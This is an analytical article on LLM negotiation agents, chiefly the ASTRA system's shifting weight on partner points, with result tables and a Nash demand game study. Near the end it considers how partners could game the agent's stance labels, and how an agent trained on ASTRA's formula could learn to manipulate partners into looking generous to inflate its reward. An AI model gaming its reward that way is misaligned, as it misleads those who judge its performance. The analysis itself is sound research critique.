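The averages show that λ followed the partner's behaviour, but a change in λ often leaves the offer unchanged, which weakens the evidence that the agent adapts. GPT-4o also sets the cap, and Kwon and colleagues guided the agent to open aggressively and then concede gradually. If the cap falls a little each turn whatever the partner does, the agent is using something like the time-dependent tactics that Faratin and colleagues described. Varying only the partner's last concession would show whether the agent is responding to the partner or just conceding over time.

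λ reliably breaks ties. The agent can score 23 points in ways that leave the partner with either 11 or 19, and any λ below 1 makes it choose 19 for the partner. So even a nearly selfish agent looks for trades that help the partner without lowering its own score, which language models without a solver often miss.

The cap can also lead the solver to propose an offer that is worse for both sides. With a cap of 26, it cannot propose 27–15, so with λ at 0.9 or 0.5 it proposes 26–14. In the paper's sample dialogue, the solver correctly computed offers under a range of caps, and the candidates included both 27–15 and 26–14. The program left the final choice to a language model, which chose 26–14.

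### Did it beat a static reward?

The baseline agent, modelled on the selfish agent of Chawla and colleagues, was trained by reinforcement learning with its own final points as the reward. Kwon and colleagues also tested their system with the ASTRA module removed. They ran 100 simulated negotiations for each row of this table, which lists the agent's points first.

| Agent | Partner | Points, all talks | Points, deals only | Walk-aways |
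|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ASTRA | No assigned personality | 21.22 to 12.98 | 24.31 to 14.50 | 16% |
| Without ASTRA | No assigned personality | 20.12 to 16.36 | 20.75 to 16.83 | 4% |
| Trained on the final score | No assigned personality | 18.86 to 19.06 | 18.86 to 19.06 | 0% |
| With ASTRA | Greedy | 7.90 to 6.68 | 24.33 to 16.20 | 85% |
| With ASTRA | Fair | 18.16 to 10.80 | 25.24 to 13.92 | 35% |

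ASTRA scored 2.4 points more than the trained agent across all negotiations. But the trained agent was Flan-T5-base, a much smaller and older language model than GPT-4o, which the researchers fine-tuned on human dialogues and then trained with PPO. The GPT-4o system without ASTRA, and so without any change of objective, already outscored the trained agent by just over half of the 2.4 points.

The comparison with and without ASTRA is fairer, because the rest of the system stays the same. The module added 3.6 points in completed deals, a highly significant difference, but only 1.1 points over all talks, because more talks failed with it. The averages imply that each side gets 5 points when a talk fails. Based on the published figures, the 1.1-point lead has a standard error of roughly 0.9, so it could be due to chance. Even if the lead were real, it could not be attributed to the changing objective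 alone, because the module adds the solver, the simulated partner and the tactics along with the changing λ. Running the same system with λ held at 0.5 throughout would isolate the effect of changing the objective.

The comparison is also a poor test of Kwon and colleagues' claim about rigid styles and diverse opponents. The trained agent met only one kind of opponent, and it doesn't look stubborn, since it closed every negotiation and split the points almost evenly. Its style could still have been soft but rigid, which the scores can't show. Only ASTRA met several kinds of partner, and its average score ranged from 7.9 to 21.2.

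The low figure comes mostly from the rule about three turns without a concession. Against greedy partners, the agent would have beaten its average of 7.9 by accepting a deal worth 8 points in every negotiation, such as one package of food and one of firewood. The loss is harder to defend with fair partners, which were models told to be fair that then held to the deal they considered fair. ASTRA walked away from 35 percent of them, taking 5 points each time. An agent that took 18 points, half its maximum, every time would have done about as well.

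(The partners' stubbornness in these tests is itself interesting. It came from a prompt, with no bargaining reward involved.)

Kwon and colleagues justify the walk-aways partly by their effect on reputation and future negotiations. Their simulations have no future negotiations, so the agent takes the losses from its threats without any later benefit. Where agents meet repeatedly, or where many agents follow similar rules, a ruthless style could stop working. MIT Sloan describes a negotiation competition between AI agents in which one entrant, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics to win and ignore fairness. The other agents routinely walked away from it. ASTRA's greedy partners also did badly, averaging 6.7 points against 13.0 for partners with no assigned personality, though they earned slightly more in the few deals they closed.

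### A fixed rule whose value depends on the partner

A static rule can still give an agent a reason to respond, as the fairness rewards in earlier experiments did. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022) studied a simple form of bargaining in which two players simultaneously demand part of 10 Czech crowns. If the demands total 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. They play 60 rounds and never exchange messages.

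The agent's reward in each round is

R = (1 − ω) · a · χ − ω · |10 − (a + b)|

Here a is the agent's demand and b is the partner's. χ is 1 if the demands are compatible and 0 if they aren't. The first term is profit. The second is a penalty for missing the total, whether the players leave money unclaimed or ask for too much. The weight ω stays fixed for the whole game, so this is a static rule paid at every turn. With ω at 0.5, it gives these rewards:

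| Agent demands | Partner demands 3 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The best demand is always whatever the partner leaves. The agent must choose before it sees b, so it has to predict b from earlier rounds, and the accuracy of that prediction limits how useful the reward is.

When the agent knows b, the best demand is the same under plain profit as it is with the penalty. The penalty matters when the agent is unsure of b. With ω at 0, asking for one crown too many forfeits the whole demand, while asking for one too few costs a single crown, so a cautious agent asks for less. With ω at 1, both mistakes reduce the reward by the same amount.

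Guy and colleagues tried 11 values of ω. Their agent planned ten rounds ahead. Its opponent was either a second agent of the same kind or a program with a fixed rule based on experiments with people. After a round that left money unclaimed, this program raised its demand by its proportional share of what was left. The table gives average total earnings in crowns, out of 600 for the two players together.

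| Players | First player | Second player | Rounds with compatible demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a vague model of its opponent, against the fixed rule | 130.6 | 141.6 | 52% |
| Agent that learns about its opponent, against the fixed rule | 180.9 | 184.6 | 66% |
| Two agents, neither learning | 219.1 | 219.1 | 77% |
| Two agents, both learning | 267.4 | 267.4 | 92% |
| Two agents, both learning, after 30 practice rounds | 282.4 | 282.6 | 97% |

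In the first test, the agent's model of the opponent had the right form but included far more random variation than the opponent actually showed. The opponent ended up with more money than the agent, which was trying to adapt to it. Guy and colleagues explain that the agent was cooperating based on a wrong prediction while the opponent followed its rule, so the agent's effort helped the opponent more than the agent.

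Suppose the agent demands 3 crowns and the opponent demands 5, which leaves 2 unclaimed. The opponent's rule gives it five-eighths of the remainder, so it raises its demand to about 6. The agent's best demand is now 4. Nothing is left unclaimed, so under its rule the opponent doesn't change its demand again, and it keeps the larger share even though it didn't adapt to the agent.

The measured gap of 11 crowns is small compared with the variation between settings, since the agent's earnings in that test ranged from 84 to 218 crowns depending on ω. Learning about the opponent had a clearer effect. It raised the agent's average by 50 crowns, much more than fine-tuning the reward did, and ω then made little difference to its earnings.

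### How a partner could game the rule

If an agent's objective responds to its partner, the partner can try to manipulate that objective. Neither study tested its agent against an opponent trained to do this, but the published rules are precise enough to show where manipulation could work.

ASTRA's stance label depends only on the direction of the partner's last move. A concession of 1 point gets the same "generous" label as a concession of 10, and an increase in the partner's demand drops out of the calculation two offers later. Suppose a partner asks for 18 points, then 26, 25, 24 and 23. ASTRA would label the first move greedy and the next three generous, even though the partner now wants 5 points more than it did at the start. If λ followed the averages, it would be near 0.3 on the last three turns. The small concessions would also keep the partner from triggering the walk-away rule.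 GPT-4o can read the earlier dialogue and might notice the trick, but the formula doesn't require it to.

The label also doesn't reflect what the agent receives. In the sample dialogue, the partner goes from offering the agent 17 points and keeping 21 to offering 16 and keeping 20. Both sides lose a point, but the offer is labeled "generous" because the partner now asks for less. ASTRA, the agent, then cuts its own demand from 30 points to 26, raising the partner's share from 10 to 14, even though the partner's new offer was worse for ASTRA. ASTRA might have conceded on that turn anyway, because it had been told to concede gradually.

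Feigned greed works less well. It pushes λ up to 0.9, prompts competitive tactics and usually ends in a walk-away. A partner could still exploit it by opening with an extreme demand that it never expected to get, then getting credit for each concession.

The agent could close most of these gaps by counting an offer as generous only if it gives the agent more points than any earlier offer from that partner, and by scaling its response to the size of the improvement. The partner in the first example would then get no credit for coming down from 26 if its opening offer had been better for the agent. The offer of 16–20 would get no credit either.

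The agent in the Nash demand game has the opposite weakness. If its partner asks for 7 crowns every round, the agent learns that 3 is the most it can get. With ω at 1, the agent has no incentive to resist, because every division that uses up the 10 crowns has a reward of 0, even one that leaves it with a single crown. ASTRA would walk away from such a partner. The adaptive agents that Weis and colleagues trained could be extorted in much the same way.

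Using ASTRA's formula as a training reward would create another problem. A 27–15 deal is worth 27 + 0.1 × 15 = 28.5 when λ is 0.9 and 27 + 0.7 × 15 = 37.5 when λ is 0.3. The agent would earn 9 more for the same deal if its partner looked generous when they closed it. It could learn to make the partner look generous, for instance by provoking an early retreat so that a concession comes later. The formula doesn't have this problem in planning, because λ is fixed before the solver runs and the program compares offers only under that value. Designers could avoid the problem in training by scoring the deal with weights that the agent's behaviour can't influence, but they would lose some of the responsiveness they wanted.

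### Changing the tactics and keeping the goal

Kwon and colleagues judge ASTRA by the points it wins for itself, the same static final score they criticise as a training reward. The agent counts the partner's points while planning because this should help it reach a good deal, so λ is closer to a tactic than to a change in the agent's objective.

Other designs make that separation explicit. *Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning for Strategic Multi-Turn Dialogue Agents* tested language models on 30 negotiation tasks and found that even the models built for reasoning failed to revise their strategy in response to the opponent. Its remedy is to keep a lasting record of the agent's goals, which guides which tactics to use and when to change them. Kitashima, Higa and Fujita, in *Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation (Student Abstract)*, give a language model ready-made strategies,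 including time-dependent concession and tit-for-tat, and let it choose among them during the negotiation.

With a fixed goal, a partner that fakes generosity can still mislead the agent about what to do next, but it can't make a bad deal count as a good one. If the agent later sees that its concessions are bringing nothing back, the goal gives it a reason to stop. ASTRA's formula has no such check within a turn, because once the partner is labelled "generous", giving up all the firewood is the higher-scoring offer.
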